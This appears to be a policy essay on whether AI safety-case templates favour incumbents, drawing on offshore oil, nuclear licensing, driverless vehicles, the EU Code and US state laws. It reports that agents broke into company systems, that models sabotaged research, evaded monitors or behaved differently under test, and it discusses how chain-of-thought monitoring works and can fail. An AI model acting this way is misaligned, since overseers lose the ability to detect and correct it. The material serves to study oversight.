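HSE also reviewed the results of its written notes in a limited number of early cases. About 10% of the notes led to a tangible improvement in equipment or management, while the rest produced clearer explanations or extra information. That figure understates the regime's effect, because operators who expected scrutiny fixed many problems before submitting their cases. One operator preparing its case found long stretches of pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on changes.

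The engineer Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues that the people who write them are prone to confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates.

Wilkinson answered Leveson in a review written in 2011 and revised in 2014. He conceded her point about bias but replied that this is why Britain and Australia rely on a regulator that challenges each case rigorously. He rejected her claim about accident rates and said she gave no source for it. Wilkinson had spent ten years in HSE's offshore division and then helped to set up Australia's regulator, so he was defending his own work. Major accidents are so rare, and so many other things changed after Piper Alpha, that accident rates can't settle the argument.

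The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) estimated the benefit of the safety case rules using 13 installations whose safety cases gave enough figures. It found that planned improvements would cut expected deaths from 4 a year to about 1.2. However, the figures came from the operators' own calculations, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. HSE also cautioned that the rules were probably not the only cause.

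Leveson compared offshore oil with the US Navy's nuclear submarines, which have an excellent safety record without safety cases. Wilkinson's strongest reply is that detailed rules work for the submarines because the Navy runs a few classes of similar boats, whereas many companies operate offshore installations, which range from floating drilling rigs to steel platforms fixed to the seabed. Offshore, he argues, rule-makers could not have kept up with the technology and would have stifled innovation, including in safety.

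This agrees with Downer's account of airliners, in which stable designs make detailed knowledge reusable. It also implies that detailed templates fit a technology better once its designs have converged, and that imposing them earlier risks causing the convergence. However, Wilkinson cites the variety of platforms as a reason for adopting safety cases, not a result of them, and the platforms already differed under the older rules.

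Researchers who favour safety cases acknowledge that the method has had little testing. In 2020, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins noted a large literature on how to structure, review and automate safety cases, but very little on whether the practice works as a whole. If no one has established that safety cases prevent accidents, it is unsurprising that no one has measured their effect on market entry or design diversity.

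### Two ways of licensing reactors

A British nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, and a standard condition of the licence is an adequate safety case. Under this regime Britain has run gas-cooled reactors, a British speciality, and an American-type light-water reactor. The regulator could judge both because neither the licence nor the safety case presupposed a particular coolant. But a state-owned industry chose those designs, so their approval doesn't show that an outsider with an unusual reactor could have entered the market.

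Since 2007 British regulators have also offered a Generic Design Assessment, which examines a reactor design before a site is chosen. The first four designs to complete it, between 2012 and 2022, were all large light-water reactors from established suppliers: the French EPR, the American AP1000, a Japanese boiling-water reactor and China's HPR1000. Three took about five years, while the AP1000 took almost ten because its developer suspended the work for several years. This goal-based process approved only familiar types of reactor in that period, most likely because those were what suppliers had to sell.

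The United States wrote its nuclear licensing rules around light-water reactors. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that the two existing routes, Part 50 and Part 52, are largely tailored to the large light-water plants already running and don't neatly fit many advanced designs. The developer of a reactor cooled by molten salt has to work out which requirements make sense for its design and persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to waive or adapt the rest.

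Those rules did not shut out every unusual design. In December 2023 the NRC approved construction of a molten-salt-cooled test reactor from the start-up Kairos Power under Part 50. The rules alone also cannot explain why so few companies built reactors. The American Action Forum, a think tank, counts only two reactors that became operational in nearly 40 years under the previous process and blames the inefficiency of that process. But light-water reactors were just as scarce, even though the rules were written for them, and high construction costs and cheap natural gas also deterred buyers.

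In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write a framework that would work for any technology. The result, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) notes that the agency finished more than a year before its legal deadline. Part 53 lets applicants base more of their design and operating choices on risk analysis and complete licensing in stages. The NRC expects this to avoid duplicated reviews and says it could significantly reduce time and cost.

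Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that Part 53 is optional and that the older routes remain open. This is a sensible way to introduce a goal-based rule, because a company with a conventional reactor can keep the certainty of the old requirements, while one with a new type no longer has to start from rules written for other designs. The choice will also make Part 53's effects hard to measure, because the firms that pick it will differ from those that don't.

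The NRC is also making familiar designs easier to license. In March 2026 Nuclear News reported that the agency wanted to use its previous approvals of large light-water reactors. The NRC has also proposed letting applicants rely on designs that the energy and defence departments have already authorized, which could help newer companies that have tested a reactor with either department. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes Part 53 as part of a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations ordered by the president. Because so many rules are changing together, it would be hard to attribute a rise in applications over the next few years to any one of them. After seven months, there is no record of how long approval under Part 53 takes or what it costs.

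### Self-driving vehicles

Of the industries that use safety cases, self-driving vehicles are the most similar to AI because their developers write safety cases for software that learns from data. They can use UL 4600 as a common format, but it is optional. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published an outline of its safety case in 2021. The main claims are that the vehicle is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy.

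The developer of a car that relies on cameras alone could make the same five claims as the developer of a truck that also uses radar and laser sensors. The differences would appear further down, where the car developer would have to show that its software can judge distance in fog or glare, and the truck developer that its vehicle copes when the sensors disagree. This is the best example so far of one format accommodating different designs. But a published outline contains few of the test results behind it, so outsiders can't tell whether assessors demanded more from the developer with the less familiar system.

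Counting the firms in the market wouldn't help much either. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. Both companies had spent billions of dollars, so the cost of a voluntary standard probably isn't why they failed. As with oil platforms and reactors, the evidence is individual cases, and nobody seems to have measured whether the standard changed who entered or what they built. California's new requirement for a structured safety case could provide the first figures if the state published each applicant's experience, the type of system it submitted, and how long the review took.

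## What published AI templates assume about how a system is built

Aurora's outline could fit many kinds of vehicle because it contains little of the evidence. Templates for frontier AI also specify the tests and records that a developer has to supply. Those requirements show that the writers usually had in mind a language model that one company trains and runs on its own servers.

### Four arguments and the systems they suit

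Goemans and colleagues sort safety arguments by the reason a system won't cause harm. In an inability argument, the model couldn't cause harm even without safeguards. In a control argument, the safeguards stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, the model could cause harm but consistently behaves well. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, add a reusable pattern for arguing that a system is no riskier than an accepted baseline.

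| Argument | Top claim | Main evidence | What the system must be like | Who can produce the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't do the dangerous thing | Scores on test tasks, compared with people of known skill | Its abilities show up in tests | Anyone with good access to the model |
| Safeguards against misuse | People can't get harmful help from the model | Attempts to break the safeguards, plans for responding | Users reach it through something the developer controls | Mainly the company that runs the model |
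| Trustworthy training | The model could do harm but won't | Training records, and theory linking the training to honesty | It learns from rewards and can argue in words | Only the developer |
| Accepted baseline | The system is no riskier than what it replaces | Side-by-side results, expert judgement | It does a job that somebody or something already does | Often the organization that uses it |

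The cyber inability template requires almost no information about the inside of the model, but it assumes that models acquire dangerous skills in roughly the same order as people. The developer tests the model on the easiest attacks and, if it can't help with those, infers that it is unlikely to pose a serious risk in others. This inference is reasonable for a general chatbot, but a program built only to search software for one kind of flaw might fail the easy tests and still find a flaw that no expert had noticed.

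The template also relies on the developer being able to act after release. Developers can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so they promise to watch for new ones, revise the case and respond. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then copy the model and nobody can withdraw it. It is fair to ask more of these developers, since a model that can't be recalled is riskier if the tests missed something. But the template is also least developed here. Feakins and colleagues point out that it supports the claim about new kinds of attack with evidence alone and doesn't argue that the evidence is enough. A developer who publishes weights would have to write that argument without an example to follow.

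For safeguards against misuse, Lee and colleagues cite a safety case by Clymer and others that combines threat models, red-teaming (in which testers try to get past the safeguards) and plans for how the organization would respond. A company that runs the model on its own servers can filter requests and close accounts, and it can cite these measures in its safety case. People who run a model on their own computers can remove the safeguards. This kind of safety case therefore favours selling access to a hosted model more than it favours any particular way of building one.

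Trustworthiness arguments depend most on how the developer trains the model. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that work, for example by producing false results. The developer trains the agent through debates in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers. The case rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debating, being good at debating makes it mostly honest, it stays honest while in use, and the company can tolerate a few errors.

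The sketch doesn't cover systems that can't argue their position in words. It also excludes systems that stop learning on release, because the sketch relies on continued training to keep the agent honest. Several research problems remain open, so no incumbent could currently complete the safety case either. An entrant with another training method could use only the top claim, since everything below it is about debate.

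The baseline argument is the most open to unusual designs, because it compares results, not how the software works. In Lee and colleagues' case study, a government uses AI to evaluate tenders. A natural baseline would be the officials who used to score the bids, and a small supplier could run that comparison with its customer's help. The argument's weakness is its baseline. Lee and colleagues note that the existing people or systems were often never formally certified, and that published safety cases tend to rely on a comparator without an explicit threshold. A system that does something nobody has done before has no baseline, so it cannot use this argument.

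### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines are much more specific about design. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary by 卜, says a safety case for a training run should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, people and software review the training data, fix exercises on which the model could score well by cheating, and track whether it behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Containment means running the model in a secured environment and keeping records that nobody can alter. Monitoring should catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and training pauses automatically if staff don't respond to an urgent alert in time.

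OpenAI wrote the guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its scores. It argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. The advice about fixing tasks and scoring is useless to a developer whose system learns without them. The advice about containment applies to nearly any software, so a developer with an unusual design could use it unchanged.

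The review procedure does not formally favor any design. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. These vetoes protect against a weak argument that two of the reviewers like, but they can also magnify a mild preference for familiar methods. Suppose three reviewers decide independently, and each has a 95% chance of accepting a familiar design and an 80% chance of accepting an equally safe but unfamiliar one. All three will accept the familiar design 86% of the time and the unfamiliar one only 51% of the time. In practice reviewers talk to one another, which would probably narrow the gap, and an unfamiliar design may deserve more doubt.

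卜 reported in September that OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice. By November the company had introduced safety cases and required reviews before staff could use a research model and before its release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. None of these measures depends on how a model reasons or learns.

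They do depend on being able to stop. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI had other products to sell in the meantime, as Boeing did during the long wait for the Max 7.

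### Europe's comparison clause

The nearest thing to a predicate in AI regulation is a clause in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign the Code to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices align with the Code. Under the Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, a signatory can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to an earlier one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The signatory makes this comparison separately for each kind of large-scale risk.

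An earlier model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the chapter was published, or if it has been through the full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report. The signatory must also know enough about the model's architecture, abilities and safeguards, and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question. The model must score no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. And it must have no known difference from the reference, in architecture or anything else, that could foreseeably raise the risk. The main benefit is that the signatory doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators to test the model for that risk.

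Incumbents find the clause easier to use because the Code presumes that a developer knows its own models well enough to use them as references. An entrant normally can't use a competitor's model, since it has no access to the model's internals. It can use a model with published weights if it has the other information it needs. A newcomer that adapts an open model may therefore qualify, while one that trains an unusual model from scratch has more trouble finding a reference.

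The limit on scores greatly reduces the incumbents' advantage. An aircraft manufacturer can amend an old certificate to cover a larger and more powerful model. An AI company can use this clause for a cheaper or smaller version of what it already sells, but not for a model that is noticeably more capable in a dangerous area. Frontier developers therefore get the least help with their most important models.

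How the clause treats new designs depends on who has to resolve the uncertainty about their risks. Read literally, the clause lets an unfamiliar architecture pass if nobody knows of a reason it would be more dangerous, and nobody may know much about a really new design. A cautious regulator would require a full assessment because so little is known. I expect most regulators would be cautious, but that would be their choice, because the clause's text doesn't require the two models to resemble each other.

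Repeated use could also cause something like predicate creep. The Code lets signatories disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk, but these gains could add up if each model became the reference for the next. The aviation working group's remedy for derivative aircraft would suit this clause too. Signatories would compare each new model with the last one that outside evaluators tested.

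### Models that reason in words

The clearest example of possible lock-in concerns how models reason. Before answering, many leading models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought. A person or another program can read this text for signs that the model intends to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this kind of monitoring an opportunity for safety that might be fragile. They accepted that it would miss some misbehaviour, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect monitorability.

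Readable reasoning has since become part of what safety cases are expected to contain. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make to continue safely:

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers
- strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so
- it never tried during use inside the company
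- monitors would detect subversive reasoning

Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that the reasoning has to stay legible. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) call monitorability "a core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases. They note that monitors could also look at a model's actions or internal activity, but that OpenAI has so far relied on the chain of thought as well.

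A model that reasons in hidden states passes long lists of numbers, rather than words, from one step to the next. A list of numbers can carry more information than a word, so such a model might reason faster or better. But a monitor has no text to read, even if the developer has no bad intentions and the model behaves well. If reviewers expect the argument from readable reasoning, the developer has to replace it or change the design.

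*Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI was exploring a technique that would make its models reveal less of their thinking, and argues that this would cross a red line. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, mentions that one of them had worked on finding the cause of a drop in monitorability in Astra-class models. The pressure to abandon readable reasoning therefore comes from frontier developers, and a template that required readable reasoning would restrain incumbents as well as entrants.

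### Why this lock-in might protect people

Suppose a monitor that watches a model's actions catches 80% of its attempts to misbehave, and a second monitor that reads its reasoning catches 80% of the rest. Out of 100 attempts, 20 get past the first monitor and 4 get past both. If the model's reasoning is hidden, the second monitor has nothing to read and all 20 succeed. A model with hidden reasoning would therefore have to misbehave only a fifth as often to be as safe.

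Its developer would struggle to show that it did. Counts of attempted misbehaviour come from the monitors, so a model that is harder to monitor may appear to misbehave less. Giving the model staged opportunities to misbehave would help, but a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test.

The benefit depends on the two monitors failing for different reasons, as with backup systems in aircraft. If the second monitor catches only a quarter of the attempts that get past the first, 15 attempts succeed with readable reasoning and 20 without. A hidden-state design that behaves slightly better could make up for that difference.

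Recent events make the concern hard to dismiss. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of OpenAI itself and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) cite this and similar incidents at other companies to argue that capability must not advance at the expense of scrutiny. Marcus says OpenAI has admitted that better monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

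A common requirement could also remove a competitive pressure that no developer can remove alone. If every frontier developer has to show that its models can be monitored, none can easily use hidden reasoning to win customers from more cautious competitors. Developers would be locked in to readable reasoning, but getting the extra performance they gave up would have put other people at risk.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, reports that OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability, and wants the first check to cover monitorability. The proposal does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass. OpenAI's own models have become harder to monitor, so it is not obviously choosing a test that suits itself, although it could still influence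 where the pass mark falls.

Part of the proposal assumes that the system predicts text. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one of several ways to judge when a system has reached a threshold. A system that plans by searching through possible actions, and never predicts text, would have no perplexity score, so evaluators would have to use the other tests to judge how dangerous it was.

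### When the familiar evidence stops working

The case for protecting readable reasoning weakens if the text stops revealing what the model is doing. Pachocki and colleagues studied how well models can solve problems without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Either ability would make the text less informative, because a model could reason without writing its steps down or leave out whatever a monitor would flag.

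Models that write out their reasoning can also become better at reasoning without written steps and at controlling their chain of thought. Better text prediction in the base model and some architecture changes improved reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text could increase control over the chain of thought. The study acknowledges that these abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

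So if a template covered only whether a model writes out its reasoning, reviewers could make two mistakes. They would keep approving models that do, even after the written reasoning had lost much of its value as evidence, and they would reject a hidden-state model whose developer had found another reliable way to monitor it. Asking developers to show how often their monitors catch misbehaviour would avoid both mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) already defines monitorability broadly enough for this, as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

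A test of results also gives developers a reason to improve. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its final output. It improved monitorability in all three models they tried, whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons: one wrote in compressed form, one had learned to evade a monitor, and one had been trained on specially written documents. The method doesn't work on models without written reasoning. But it suggests that a developer whose model fails a monitorability test may be able to fix the problem without abandoning a familiar design, and entrants could probably use the method too.

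A performance test would work in practice only if testers could measure the result well. To find the share of misbehaviour that monitors catch, testers have to know about the attempts the monitors missed, so they usually plant attempts themselves, and these may be easier to spot than real ones. AISI says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. For now, a reviewer might reasonably prefer a design that leaves text to read, even without knowing exactly how much the text helps.

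### A safer design with the wrong evidence

A template can also obstruct a design that is easier to verify. Goemans and colleagues mention research on "guaranteed safe AI", which aims to give AI systems strong quantitative safety guarantees. In one version, a capable model proposes actions, and a separate program allows an action only if it comes with a proof that the chance of harm is below a set limit, according to a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world.

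Suppose a new company offers such a system for scheduling repairs on a power grid, and the reviewer expects the cyber inability template. The complete system scores zero on the hacking exercises because the checker blocks everything except scheduling decisions, but the reviewer may object that the test didn't show what the model inside can do. If the company removes the checker and tests the model alone, the model may outperform the apprentice, and the inability claim would then fail. Neither result has much to do with why the system is safe.

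The company could still make its argument under the published templates. Goemans and colleagues accept mathematical proofs as a kind of evidence, and Lee and colleagues include formal methods in their list. The company could argue that its checker is a safeguard and omit the inability argument. But it would have to write a bespoke case, while a competitor with a chatbot could fill in an existing template.

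Its main advantage might also go unrewarded. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative standard, no unacceptable risk, because they don't think anyone can yet reliably test a frontier model against a numerical one. That was an honest choice for the models they had in mind, but it leaves the grid company with no official threshold to meet. If the company proves that the chance of harm is less than one in a million, a reviewer may give that proof no more credit than a competitor's good test scores.

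The reviewer would still be right to want more than the proof, because a proof about a model of the grid applies to the real grid only as far as the model is accurate. The model might leave out a faulty sensor or an operator who ignores an alarm. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react to MCAS failed in this way. Tests that compare the model's predictions with what happens on a real grid, and look for situations the model doesn't cover, would be more useful for this system than hacking scores.

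This example is hypothetical, and guaranteed safe AI is still mostly research, so the example can't show that templates have already kept a safer product off the market. But it helps separate two kinds of missing evidence. The developer of the hidden-state model can't show that anyone would notice if it misbehaved, whereas the grid company can show how its system prevents harm, but not in the expected way. A reviewer who insists on the usual documents will reject both, but can tell them apart by asking what would stop or reveal a failure.

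### Whether developers can swap the parts

Defenders of templates reply that a developer with an unusual system can replace the parts that don't apply and keep the rest. Lee and colleagues designed their patterns as modular pieces that developers can combine, and they treat their categories as different ways of describing an argument rather than requirements it must meet. OpenAI expects its guidelines to evolve and, according to 卜, has asked for outside feedback.

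That works well where the parts are independent. The grid company could reuse sections on securing its computers and on responding to incidents. Even a hidden-state developer could reuse everything OpenAI does to keep a model contained.

Apollo's document is modular, but its four claims are harder to separate because much of the evidence comes from one source, the model's reasoning. If a developer can't show that monitors would detect subversive reasoning, its claim that the model never attempted subversion inside the company is weaker, because some attempts may have gone unnoticed. The test results are also less convincing, since reading the reasoning is one way to find out whether the model knew it was being tested. A developer that changes how its model reasons therefore loses support for three of the four claims.

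Feakins and colleagues raise a related objection to proposals for separate safety cases at separate stages, such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They want developers to consider the dangers of a new architecture before building it, such as one that performs better but obscures its reasoning. A developer who did this could find out early that a design would be hard to defend, and might drop it.

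The first developer with a new kind of system would also have to write the replacement part. Lee and colleagues built their taxonomy from 112 studies published by August 2025, so it records arguments that people had already made and would have no pattern for that system.

Software could make reviewers less flexible. Lee and colleagues propose a "validator" that government bodies or accredited assessors would use to check whether a safety case is complete and consistent, and a registry for comparing approved cases. Both would save time and catch omissions. But a program that checks for completeness needs a list of expected contents, and it may not distinguish a section left out for a good reason from one the developer forgot. The tool would need a way to record why an item doesn't apply, as UL 4600 allows for vehicles, and reviewers would need to be willing to read the explanation.

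A template is easiest to revise while it is optional. When the inability argument for hacking stopped working for the strongest models, their developers could stop using it. If a template were written into law, changing it could take years, as it has with the rules for derivative aircraft.

It also matters whose designs prompt the revisions. If OpenAI's models become too hard to monitor by reading their reasoning, OpenAI will need another safety argument, and it is well placed to get that argument accepted as the new standard. An entrant that needed the same change a year earlier would have had much less influence. One could check for this by comparing when reviewers first accept a substitute for readable reasoning with when the leading developers first need one. If reviewers had already refused equally good substitutes from small developers, the template would have been protecting incumbents.

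## Who AI safety rules cover, what compliance costs and who wants them

None of the main rules for frontier AI requires a safety case under that name. American state laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which describes how the company finds and limits the most serious risks from its models. A framework covers a company's general procedures, while a safety case argues that a particular system is safe enough. Most new AI companies don't have to produce either.

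### What each rule requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers frontier developers, which are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only large ones must also write, publish and follow a framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

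Nobody has to approve these documents. A developer can publish them on the day it releases the model, so the law does not cause the kind of delay that Rogers and Stern studied in medical devices. Like a British offshore operator, the developer must follow the rules it wrote for itself, but no specialist checks beforehand whether those rules are good enough.

One clause could still lead to an expected template, because it requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The leading companies had frameworks before the law passed, so the consensus will mostly reflect what they already do. A developer with an unusual system can explain why a practice doesn't apply, but can't be sure the state will accept the explanation.

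New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is now close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators stopped defining large developers by computing power and adopted the $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the law. That office could gradually teach companies what it wants to see, as HSE did with its early offshore cases.

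Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. It is the only one of the three laws to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits are annual and start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law otherwise generally follows the other two. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor checks compliance with the law. A developer might therefore pass with a weak framework that it follows faithfully.

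The EU's rules reach more companies. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, whatever the developer's revenue. The Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a safety case, because signatories must explain in their report on such a model why its risks are acceptable. The Code lets smaller firms comply in simpler ways but doesn't exempt them.

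In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company has since agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord doesn't bind entrants, but it lets six incumbents write the first version of standards that a later law might adopt.

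| Rule | Who has the main duties | Framework | Outside review | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Required | Developers disclose any they use | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Required | No audit required | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | Required | Yearly audit from 2028 | Not required |
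| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Required | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Similar justification required |
| White House accord | The six signatories | Internal standards promised | Auditor promised | Not mentioned |

### Who is exempt

California's law covers only companies that have used, or intend to use, that much computing power themselves. A start-up that adapts another company's model normally uses far less. New York's law excludes companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A program that does only one job, such as the hypothetical grid scheduler, falls outside California's definition no matter how much computing power went into it.

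Legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and they narrowed the bill as it advanced. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they addressed opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the computing threshold and dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030.

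The computing threshold can favour new designs, since a developer whose method reaches the same ability with a tenth of the computing may stay exempt. But such a model could be as dangerous as one above the threshold. The law's findings acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. The law therefore requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover them. Knowing this in advance would help a small company plan its budget.

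The revenue threshold exempts some well-funded companies. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors could train one of the world's largest models before selling anything. California would treat it as a frontier developer, but not as a large one unless it had an affiliate with high revenue. New York's original definition, based on computing power, would probably have given it the same duties as the leading developers.

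Requirements also jump at the revenue thresholds. In California, a frontier developer with $499 million in revenue must provide a short report on each model. At $501 million, it must also provide a framework, summaries of its risk assessments and regular reports on risks from using its models internally. In Illinois, it would also need an auditor.

If those extra duties cost $13 million a year and the company keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of revenue, it would need another $65 million in sales to be as well off as before. A fast-growing AI company could pass that point within months, so the added cost probably wouldn't persuade it to limit its sales. A slow-growing company might take years to reach it. Trebbi and colleagues found a similar problem among midsize firms across the US economy.

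### What compliance costs compared with training

No one seems to have published a measurement of what any of these AI laws costs a developer, although California's has been in force for 11 months. A comparison with training costs therefore has to use assumptions. The $13 million used above assumes that a company has 20 employees working on its framework, safety tests and reports, plus six outside assessors, and that each person costs $500,000 a year, including overheads.

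We can estimate the cost of training from the hardware. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second if it runs at 40% of its top speed. A model at the American threshold would then need:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, this costs about $140 million. A run ten times larger would cost about $1.4 billion. These estimates leave out staff, data and failed experiments, and newer chips may be cheaper per operation.

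| | Company just above both thresholds | Leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue (assumed) | $500 million | $50 billion |
| One training run a year | $140 million | $1.4 billion |
| $13 million of compliance, as a share of training | 9% | 0.9% |
| $13 million of compliance, as a share of revenue | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| $200 million of compliance, as a share of training | 143% | 14% |
| $200 million of compliance, as a share of revenue | 40% | 0.4% |

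Compliance costs the smaller company much more relative to its size, as the theory of fixed costs predicts. Even if the leader spent three times as much on compliance, that would be less than 3% of its training cost. But a company that can raise $140 million for a single training run can probably raise another $13 million, so a cost of this size would rarely keep it out of the market.

The $200 million figure comes from Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity to evaluate AI, or at least $200 million a year on average. No law requires this spending, and much of it may build services that other companies can use, so it isn't a measure of what compliance costs. But if regulators or customers began to treat spending on this scale as normal, the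 smaller company would pay more for assurance than for training. The laws as written threaten entrants much less than the leaders' voluntary practices would if they became compulsory.

AI tools could reduce these costs by drafting the documents. If writing accounts for $2.5 million of the $13 million, testing for $7.5 million and outside assessors for $3 million, using AI to cut the cost of writing by 80% would lower the total only to $11 million. If AI also halved the cost of testing, the total would fall to $7.25 million, and the assessors' share would rise from 23% to 41%. Cheaper drafting would also have saved offshore operators little, since most of their spending went on physical changes.

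Newcomers might gain more than this arithmetic implies, because a drafting tool could explain a process that experienced firms already know, though it couldn't explain reviewers' unwritten expectations. AI drafting could also produce longer documents for the same few people to read. Offshore safety cases passed 1,000 pages without AI, and a developer's own model might fluently write what Haddon-Cave called paper safety. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI drafting makes safety documents cheaper once reviewers' time is included.

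### A small pool of assessors

A developer can more easily hire people to write a safety case than people qualified to check it. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), checkers need expertise in testing frontier models, access to the company's information, and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company. Few organizations meet all three conditions.

Anthropic has given employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's six-member team at Anthropic uses the company's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions. It also works with Accenture and SecureBio. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR as assessors.

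Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, which equals two years of work for one specialist. If each of the accord's six signatories wanted two such assessments a year, they would need 24 full-time specialists. A seventh company would have to wait or outbid the others, and if it had just become a large developer under the Illinois law, it might have only 90 days. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delayed start of the Illinois audits leaves about a year and a half to build expertise.

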